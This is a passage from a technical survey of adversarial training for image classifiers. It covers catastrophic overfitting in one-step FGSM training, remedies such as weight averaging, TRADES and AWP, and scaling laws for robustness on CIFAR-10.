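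Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM, the training attack, would have thought the network had suddenly become much more robust.

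FGSM fails here because its single step can overshoot. If the loss along the attack direction peaks at a step of 3/255 and is low again at 8/255, a full step of 8/255 jumps over the peak and lands on an image that the network classifies correctly, while PGD can find the peak. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

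Other weak attacks can cause the same failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it in training with two-step PGD at larger budgets, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it for a one-step attack other than FGSM.

### Random starts, gradient alignment and noise

Wong and colleagues found that a small change often prevents the collapse. They start FGSM from a random point within the budget, take one step, and project the result back into the budget. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with 50-step PGD at 8/255:

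| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

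They suggested that plain FGSM fails because its perturbations lack variety. It changes every colour value by the full budget, so the network would learn to resist only such extreme perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network on PGD perturbations forced to the same extremes. The network still reached 50.6% robust accuracy, about the same as with ordinary PGD.

An alternative explanation is that random starts work by making the perturbation shorter, since the projection cuts off part of the step. The gradient predicts the change in loss more accurately over a short distance. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended random-start method produces perturbations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for random starts, with early stopping in both cases. Random starts also prevented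 the collapse only at smaller budgets, since robust accuracy with them was 0% at a budget of 10/255.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero if the gradient points the same way at both places, in which case a single step remains reliable. In the network that collapsed at epoch 23, the average cosine had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05. GradAlign prevented collapse even at 32/255 but tripled the training time.

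de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, obtained similar or better robustness at a third of GradAlign's cost. They add noise of up to twice the budget, take a full FGSM step from there, and leave the result outside the budget if it lands there. These perturbations are longer than those of the random-start method, yet training does not collapse. Length alone therefore cannot explain the problem. De Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise left the loss surface about as smooth as GradAlign did, which may be why it works.

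### Tracking the weights and their moving average

These remedies change the attack or the loss. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan asked where the weights go during a collapse and why training does not bring them back. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved both the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄, which changes after each update as follows:

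$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w, \qquad \tau = 0.9995$$

Each update moves the average 0.05% of the way towards the current weights. The latest 100 batches contribute about 5% of the average, and the latest 1,400 batches, or three and a half epochs, contribute half. The average does not affect training, but the network can be tested with it in place of the current weights. Batch normalization rescales activations using their usual mean and spread, which need to be recalculated for the averaged weights. Pan did this on 4,096 training images before each test, because the averaged network did no better than guessing with the old values.

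Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three training runs. In the run Pan examined most closely, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. With averaged weights, robust accuracy stayed at 44–46% over the whole period, and the cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.75.

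### A path on which the training loss barely changes

Pan then measured what lies between the two sets of weights by moving from the average to the current weights in a straight line:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w})$$

The interpolated weights equal the average at α = 0 and the current weights at α = 1. Pan interpolated between the weights in twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the FGSM attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed weights. On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly beyond α = 0.6.

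This explains why training does not repair the damage. With learning rate η, a gradient step moves the weights along a direction v by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L \cdot v$$

on average. If the loss hardly changes along v, this is close to zero, and nothing pulls the weights back. Random differences between batches can then carry them further and further along v. The loss contains no information about the lost robustness because its only attack, FGSM, has stopped working.

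The path may be less flat than the 7.5% change in loss makes it seem. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all ten classes. This makes the minimum possible loss about 1.4, while guessing gives a loss of 2.3. At a loss of 1.9, for example, a 7.5% change would be about a sixth of the range between those two values. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the minimum loss would be a fairer test.

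Pan argues that the average of the weights stays robust because random movements cancel out, but this explanation is also incomplete. The movements cancel if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, but if the weights drift away, the average follows after a delay. Both seem to happen in practice. Among 11 collapses on CIFAR-10 in released benchmark runs, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did in four cases and not at all in seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine recoverable cases, sometimes only one epoch after the weights.

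Pan concludes that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average. The measurements above used plain FGSM, so random drift cannot fully explain them. Something must also push the weights in a consistent direction.

### The last few hundred batches

The collapse seems to come without warning in measurements taken once per epoch, or about every 380 batches, so Pan repeated the measurements every 50 batches. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, so the training attack weakened first. Robustness then fell over about 75 batches.

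Calculating that cosine requires running PGD. Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that adds almost no computation, the cosine between the input gradients before and after the FGSM step, because one-step training already does nearly all the computation needed for both gradients. In one run, this second cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly diverge until around batch 3,825.

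Images failed at different times. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images and counted an image as failed when PGD-10 fooled the network on it at three checkpoints in a row. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had started with a smaller median logit gap (1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). In a second training run, images failed in a moderately similar order (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

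The process ends in gradient masking. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step PGD attack still succeeded. From then on, the network trains on nearly harmless perturbations, and testing it with a weak multi-step attack is as misleading as testing it with FGSM.

### Resetting the weights to their average

If the average is still robust when the weights collapse, one can simply copy it back. Pan's guard does this during training:

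1. Update the moving average after every batch.
2. After each epoch, measure the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and record the best value so far.
3. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below that best value, replace the weights with the average and continue training.
4. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five in total.
5. At the end, keep the weights with the best held-out PGD-10 accuracy.

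The threshold of 8 points comes from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

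The guard needs a training method whose average remains robust. Pan built one that starts FGSM from a random point and penalizes differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images, both image by image and across the batch. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, had already compared more than twenty fast methods under one protocol, which supplies the other rows here. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet:

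| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Best earlier fast method on each dataset | 50.10% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method with the guard | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the protocol keeps the most robust weights from the whole run. Training took 1.05 hours with Pan's method, 0.7–0.8 hours with the strongest of the fast methods that use less compute, and about two hours with PGD.

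Only the CIFAR-10 result is evidence that the guard helps. Two of the four runs without the guard collapsed, and the mean was 29.1%. No run collapsed with the guard, although it triggered a reset in only one of four. It never triggered a reset on the other two datasets, so the gains there come from the penalties. Pan also chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset by comparing AutoAttack accuracies. If those accuracies were measured on the test images, as they appear to have been, part of the half-point lead may come from this tuning.

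Pan notes that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A simple control gives better evidence that resetting works. Pan reset the run that would have collapsed at epoch 18, without measuring anything, and it finished at 49.99%.

The guard does not fix plain FGSM training. With the guard, plain FGSM reached 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's result without it. With no limit on resets, the guard reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself losing robustness. The guard can also miss a collapse. In one run without the guard, held-out PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 59% while test accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 25.6%.

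### Features that disable the attack

A competing explanation looks for the cause in the data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, propose that the network finds easy, fragile features attractive and breaks FGSM in order to rely on them. To test this, they added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

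$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

A pattern's strength β is the largest change it makes to any colour value. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse. Adding very weak patterns made little difference, and very strong ones were enough for robust classification on their own. But when β was close to the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero. At that strength, the patterns predicted the label perfectly on clean images but were too weak to withstand an attack.

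To test which features each network used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the patterns from images or gave images the pattern of another class. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original image content, while a standard network used only the patterns. The FGSM-trained network at first behaved like the PGD-trained one, but after its robustness collapsed around epoch 8, it used only the patterns.

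They also found that the curvature of the loss rose steeply at first under both kinds of adversarial training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising sharply under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. They suggest that combining the two kinds of features requires a more nonlinear network, and that the extra curvature has the side effect of making FGSM fail. The network can then go back to relying on the easy features. When they removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network didn't need to combine the two, curvature stayed low and training never collapsed.

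This is strong evidence that features can cause a collapse, because the experimenters changed only the data. It is less certain whether the same features cause it in ordinary photographs. When fine detail was filtered out of CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy after FGSM training rose from 0.0% to 47.0% at 8/255 but stayed at 0.0% at 16/255. In a related finding on unaltered images, Wei and colleagues' measure of how much classes share features fell to 2.1 after the collapse, compared with 9.0 at the end of ordinary robust overfitting.

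The useful pattern could also come from the attack itself. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that FGSM perturbations carry information about the network used to generate them, and that some channels learn to recognize it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare this with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer. They added a loss term that penalized perturbations for matching the average perturbation for their class. At 16/255, this raised the final PGD-10 accuracy of random-start FGSM training from 0% to 34%, although AutoAttack accuracy was only 14.8%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped, but the collapse soon returned.

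Findings differ on where in the network the change happens. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, report that the early layers distort first and most, forming shortcuts that defeat one-step attacks. Pan found that the weights moved most in the later layers, but these layers also contain most of the weights, and a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later ones. Restoring the fifth of the tensors (blocks of weights) that had changed most, by one measure, raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. The damage is therefore probably spread across many layers. By contrast, Andriushchenko and Flammarion restored most of the gradient alignment in a one-layer network with four filters by deleting a single filter that amplified noise.

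Weight drift and fragile features are compatible explanations because they account for different parts of the collapse. The flat training loss explains why the weights do not return, while easy features could push them in a consistent direction, which random drift does not. The rise in clean accuracy fits this account, since a network that no longer has to withstand attacks can use fragile features freely. Repeating Pan's interpolation on the images with added patterns would test the connection. If the average followed the weights only when the patterns overlapped with the image content, features would probably be the source of the push.

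## Trials of changes to the loss, the labels and the weights

Multi-step adversarial training is much less prone to sudden collapse than one-step training, but it still overfits and lowers clean accuracy. Researchers have proposed many changes to reduce these problems, each based on an idea about what makes a network robust. A method's gain supports the idea behind it only if the gain holds up under strong attacks and comes from the change the idea describes. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

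### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

A network can fail on an attacked image because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because the clean image lies too close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

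The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

L is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities. If an attack moves the probabilities of two classes from 80% and 20% to 50% each, the divergence is 0.19. With the usual β of 6, the penalty is then about 1.2, compared with a clean loss of 0.22. The penalty does not involve the true label, so the attack searches for the largest change in the prediction, whether or not it was correct.

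Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18. Subtracting robust from clean accuracy gives the boundary error:

| β | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 34.2% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

As intended, the penalty lowers the boundary error and raises the clean error, though with diminishing returns. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by one.

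Most of the lead that TRADES showed in 2019, when it reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20 compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, did not come from its loss. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training improved by a similar amount with early stopping. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) used early stopping for both methods and tested them with a stronger set of attacks. TRADES reached 51.91% and ordinary adversarial training 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points between runs. Raising the perturbation budget in training to 9.6/255 brought ordinary training to 51.81%. Separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness make the trade-off easier to control, but a network can gain nearly as much robustness without them.

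A variant called MART gives the penalty more weight on images the network tends to misclassify. It reached 51.93% in the same trials, but it can mask gradients. One large MART network, trained with extra data, had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

TRADES can mask gradients too, depending on the random seed. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different seeds. One network's accuracy was 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another's was 28.7% and 10.4%, so anyone choosing between them by PGD-10 accuracy would have picked the much weaker network. The researchers counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under a gradient-free attack. With a batch size of 256, all ten runs were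 unstable at a β of 1, seven at 3 and none at 6.

In an unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones. The perturbations were therefore making the images easier to classify, much as FGSM perturbations can after one-step training collapses. Some unstable runs later recovered without intervention.

### Perturbing the weights during training

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is based on the idea that robust overfitting comes from a sharp loss surface. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed attacking the weights as well as the images:

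$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(w+v,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size in each layer l relative to the layer's own weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images.
2. Move the weights one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss on those attacked images, typically by 0.5% of their length.
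3. Calculate the training gradient at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient.

This adds about 8% to the training time. For a Wide ResNet, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. These gains are larger than the variation between seeds, which was less than 0.40 points over five runs.

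Most of the benefit of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) comes from preventing the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks with and without AWP. AWP raised the best accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.3% to 55.5% and the final accuracy from 45.1% to 54.6%.

The evidence links flatter loss surfaces to a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but not always to higher robust accuracy. A network that does equally badly on both sets of images also has no gap. Of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared before adding AWP, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy. Raising γ to 2% flattened the surface further but made the network less robust.

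Yu and colleagues also tried perturbing the weights to raise the loss on only some of the images. Doing this for images with a low loss was enough to stop overfitting, but doing it for images with a high loss was not. They conclude that preventing overfitting requires keeping the network from memorizing easy images. A hard image also has a low loss once the network has memorized it, so this result may not conflict with the evidence that networks overfit by memorizing hard images. Tracking the same hard images throughout training would help settle whether it does.

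The gain from their own version of AWP, which perturbs the weights using only low-loss images, depended heavily on the attack. With ordinary adversarial training of a Wide ResNet, this version beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD-20, but by only 0.8 points under an attack that targets the gap between class scores instead of the usual loss.

### Averaging the weights

The moving average of the weights that Pan used to reverse collapses in one-step training also helps in multi-step training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, proposed weight averaging as a substitute for an ensemble, because adversarially training several networks takes a lot of computation. In the trials by Gowal and colleagues, weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, slightly more than switching to TRADES did. It also kept accuracy high for about 25 epochs,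 so the result depended less on when training stopped.

Averaging the weights does not prevent robust overfitting, however, because the average follows the current weights as they overfit. *MEAT* (2024) reports that robust accuracy falls about as fast with averaging as without it.

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reasoned that an average of weights behaves like an ensemble, which works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Averaging should therefore help more if robust accuracy does not decline during training. They tested this with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, and found that it prevented the decline. Without averaging, CutMix gave about the same best robust accuracy as ordinary random cropping. With averaging, it was 3.06 points better. Cutout, which blanks out part of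 an image, did not prevent overfitting and benefited less from averaging.

These results fit the ensemble idea well. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that networks saved at different times had the same overall accuracy but differed on individual images. Averaging still helped when extra training data had already eliminated overfitting, so stopping the late decline cannot be its only benefit.

### Soft labels from a robust teacher

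Soft labels reduce robust overfitting, perhaps because they let a network keep features that several classes share. In adversarial distillation, the labels come from a robust teacher network. The student learns to match them on attacked images by minimizing

$$-\sum_c q_c(x)\, \log p_c(x+\delta)$$

where q is the teacher's probability for class c on the clean image and p is the student's on the attacked one.

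Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found that among public robust models, teachers with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to have less robust students. When the teacher was an earlier copy of the student's architecture, saving it at its most robust epoch reduced overfitting in the student, while saving it at the end of training made it worse.

Lee and Chung trace the problem to images that a student cannot learn to classify robustly. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six methods with ten seeds each, and looked for training images that every network misclassified at its most robust epoch. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a Wide ResNet. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so wrong labels cannot explain most of them.

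A two-class example shows how such an image causes harm. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is p − q, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student cannot detect the feature that identifies the image, so p is 0.5. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image has no effect. If the teacher can detect the feature and gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49. It stays large until the student becomes confident in some other way, for example by memorizing the noise in that image.

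Lee and Chung proved that, for a two-layer student, the memorized noise eventually outweighs the robust feature the student learned. The student's robust error on new data is then about one half or more, but it approaches zero with an uncertain teacher. The proof assumes the mismatch by forcing the student's weights to ignore one feature throughout training.

They then compared two real teachers across five distillation methods. Uncertainty here is the entropy of the teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images, which can be at most 2.30 for ten classes:

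| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's AutoAttack accuracy | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall in the student's robust accuracy after its peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

The worst distillation method with the uncertain teacher reached 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best with the confident teacher reached 43.9%, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Early stopping would probably remove about half of the difference. Under PGD-20, the students differed by 12.5 points at the end of training but by about 5.8 points at their peaks.

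This comparison does not isolate the effect of the teacher's uncertainty, because the teachers also differ in size and training data. Lee and Chung got better evidence by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Robust accuracy fell under ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but stayed stable with an uncertain teacher. A more direct test would use one teacher and soften its labels only on the unlearnable images.

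### Guides that learn alongside the target

Instead of choosing a fixed teacher, one can train a guide network together with the target. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, use a ResNet-18 to guide a larger Wide ResNet. Apart from constant factors, the guide minimizes

$$L(g(x), y) + \|t(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\overline{t(x+\delta)} - g(x)\|^2$$

where g(x) contains the guide's class scores and t(x+δ) the target's scores under attack. The target learns only from the middle term, so it copies the guide and never uses the labels directly. The bar means that the last term changes only the guide, pulling it towards scores that the target can produce under attack.

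The idea is that a somewhat less accurate guide teaches better. In an earlier method without the last term, letting the shared term update the guide lowered the guide's clean accuracy and made the target more robust. This resembles Lee and Chung's finding that a teacher should not be confident where its student cannot match it. However, the update also changes the guide in other ways, so the experiment does not show that the lower accuracy caused the improvement.

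The two versions of AdaGAT reached 53.59% and 53.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.23% for the earlier guide method and 53.40% for TRADES. Both versions beat TRADES by less than half a point, and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Varying λ between 1 and 3 changed the result by 1.2 points.

Their comparison also shows that weak tests can mislead. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, had the highest accuracy under PGD-20 (59.54%) but the lowest under AutoAttack (40.30%).

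### Rescaling the activations

Some methods add a small module that changes the activations inside the network, in the hope of weakening fragile features. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, insert such a module, called A3, near the end of the network. A small learned layer selects some of the channels. The module then adds up the sizes of all the activations (s₁) and of those in the selected channels (s₂), and calculates

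$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 100 and s₂ is 30, f is 0.74, so the selected channels shrink to 26% of their size and the others to 74%.

During training, the module also produces an amplified copy, multiplying the selected channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. One added loss penalizes the network if its attenuated version does worse on attacked images than its amplified version does on clean ones. Another pulls the attenuated scores for clean and attacked images toward each other and pushes them away from the amplified scores. At test time, the network uses only the attenuated activations.

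Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with earlier modules on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They also switched A3 off at test time in a network trained with it:

| Network | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| CAS, which suppresses channels (2021) | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFS, which suppresses channels (2021) | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| A3 | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off at test time | 51.6% | 46.7% |

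The two older modules raised accuracy under PGD-20 but lowered it under AutoAttack. A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20 and by 3.0 under AutoAttack. With the module turned off at test time, 2.4 points of the gain remained under either attack. Rescaling at test time thus adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, so it seems mainly to make PGD less effective. Most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from how the module and its losses train the rest of the network. The results only weakly support the idea that attenuating fragile features at test time makes a network robust.

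Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Attacks grew stronger with more steps and larger budgets, and the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack was weaker than the gradient-based ones. But Popovic and colleagues warned that passing such checks does not prove a defence is sound, and none of the attacks was adaptive. An adaptive attacker could, for example, compute perturbations with the module off or with its channel selection fixed, then apply them to the complete network. The three-point gain is provisional until someone tries such an attack. The gain was also smaller with other training losses (2.3 points with TRADES and 1.4 with MART), and Gonçalves and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds.

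### Rankings across studies

The older methods are still the usual baselines. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses TRADES and MART, Teymourian and colleagues use TRADES with a β of 6, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AWP with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Three studies report AutoAttack accuracy for Wide ResNets of the same size:

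| Method | Wu and colleagues (2020) | Liu and colleagues (2025) | Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.60% | 51.69% | 48.18% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 53.40% | 49.33% |
| MART | 51.10% | 51.10% | 48.51% |
| Best result with the study's own method | 56.17% (AWP with TRADES) | 53.87% (AdaGAT) | 51.62% (A3) |

TRADES beats ordinary adversarial training by 0.5 to 1.7 points in all three studies, but MART does not beat it consistently. MART's results in the 2020 and 2025 studies match to two decimal places under three attacks, so they probably come from the same network and count as one piece of evidence.

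Results for ordinary adversarial training vary by 4.4 points between studies, more than any new method gains over it within a single study. The network with A3 is slightly less robust than the ordinary adversarially trained networks in the other two studies. Differences in training schedules, and in how researchers choose which weights to keep, could explain this variation. A percentage from one study is therefore a poor guide to how a method would rank in another.

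Differences of half a point mean little, even within a single study. The spreads in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reach about 0.7 points, more than AdaGAT's lead over TRADES. AWP's gain has the best support of those in the table, because it held under AutoAttack and was several times larger than the variation over five runs. A fair ranking of the newer methods would need one training protocol, several seeds and adaptive attacks.

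## Studies of data, model size and architecture

Changes to the loss, the labels and the weights raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a few percentage points, to about 56% in the best trial above. The most robust networks now score over 75%, and most of the further gain came from larger networks and far more training images. The results below use CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

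### Why robustness needs a larger network

A standard network only has to put each training image on the correct side of a decision boundary, while a robust one has to do this for every perturbed version of the image as well. These versions form a box around the image, and Mądry and colleagues argued that separating boxes can require a much more complicated boundary than separating points.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, with two cats at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) and a dog at (2, −0.5). The horizontal axis separates the cats from the dog. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.9, each point becomes a square of possible inputs. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line has both cat squares on one side and the dog square on the other. The boundary has to bend around the dog square, and a linear classifier's boundary cannot bend.

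To test the effect of network size on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network (two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 neurons after them) and kept doubling its size. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ordinary ResNet with one ten times as wide. As the networks grew, PGD training reached a lower loss on perturbed images, and attacks made for one network became less effective against another.

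The smallest networks gave every image the same class after PGD training, although clean training made them accurate. This suggests that they lacked the capacity for a robust solution, but training may instead have failed to find one that they could represent. Starting PGD training from the clean-trained weights would help distinguish these explanations.

### Generated training images

A common remedy for robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is to mix millions of generated, labelled images with the 50,000 real ones during adversarial training.

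Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the mix while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. They drew on 50 million generated images:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
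| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mix. The gain over real images is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tested the final weights. Early stopping would have most helped the network in the first row, since it was trained on the same 50,000 images a thousand times.

The quality of the generator matters as well as the number of images. A large Wide ResNet trained in 2021 on 100 million generated images reached 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one of the same size trained in 2023 on 50 million images from a better generator reached 70.7%. Other details of training may also have changed, so a better-controlled test would vary only the quality of the generator.

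### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They obtained seven levels of image quality by using three generators and stopping one of them early. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The FID ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. With rare exceptions, they trained a network on each image only once.

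They then fitted a formula for the test loss of a network with N parameters trained on D images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. B and E depend on the FID, so worse images make extra data less useful and raise E. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs on the best images and used three other datasets to fit the effect of image quality. The formula then predicted the losses on two held-out datasets. It fitted the worst images poorly, but a more complex formula that covered them led to similar conclusions.

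The scaling laws can be used to divide a computing budget between parameters and images. A simpler analysis, based on the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, shows how the best division depends on image quality. If the budget grows tenfold and the images are good, the network should be about 3.6 times as large and trained on about 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, it should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on about 1.9 times as many.

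By this standard, the record-holding network at the time, WRN-70-16, was too large for its training budget. It was a Wide ResNet with 70 layers, 16 times the basic width and 267 million parameters. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their largest network, a WRN-94-16, processed 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct generated ones, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

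Scale alone won't close the remaining gap, because the fitted scaling law levels off near 90% robust accuracy even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate as roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

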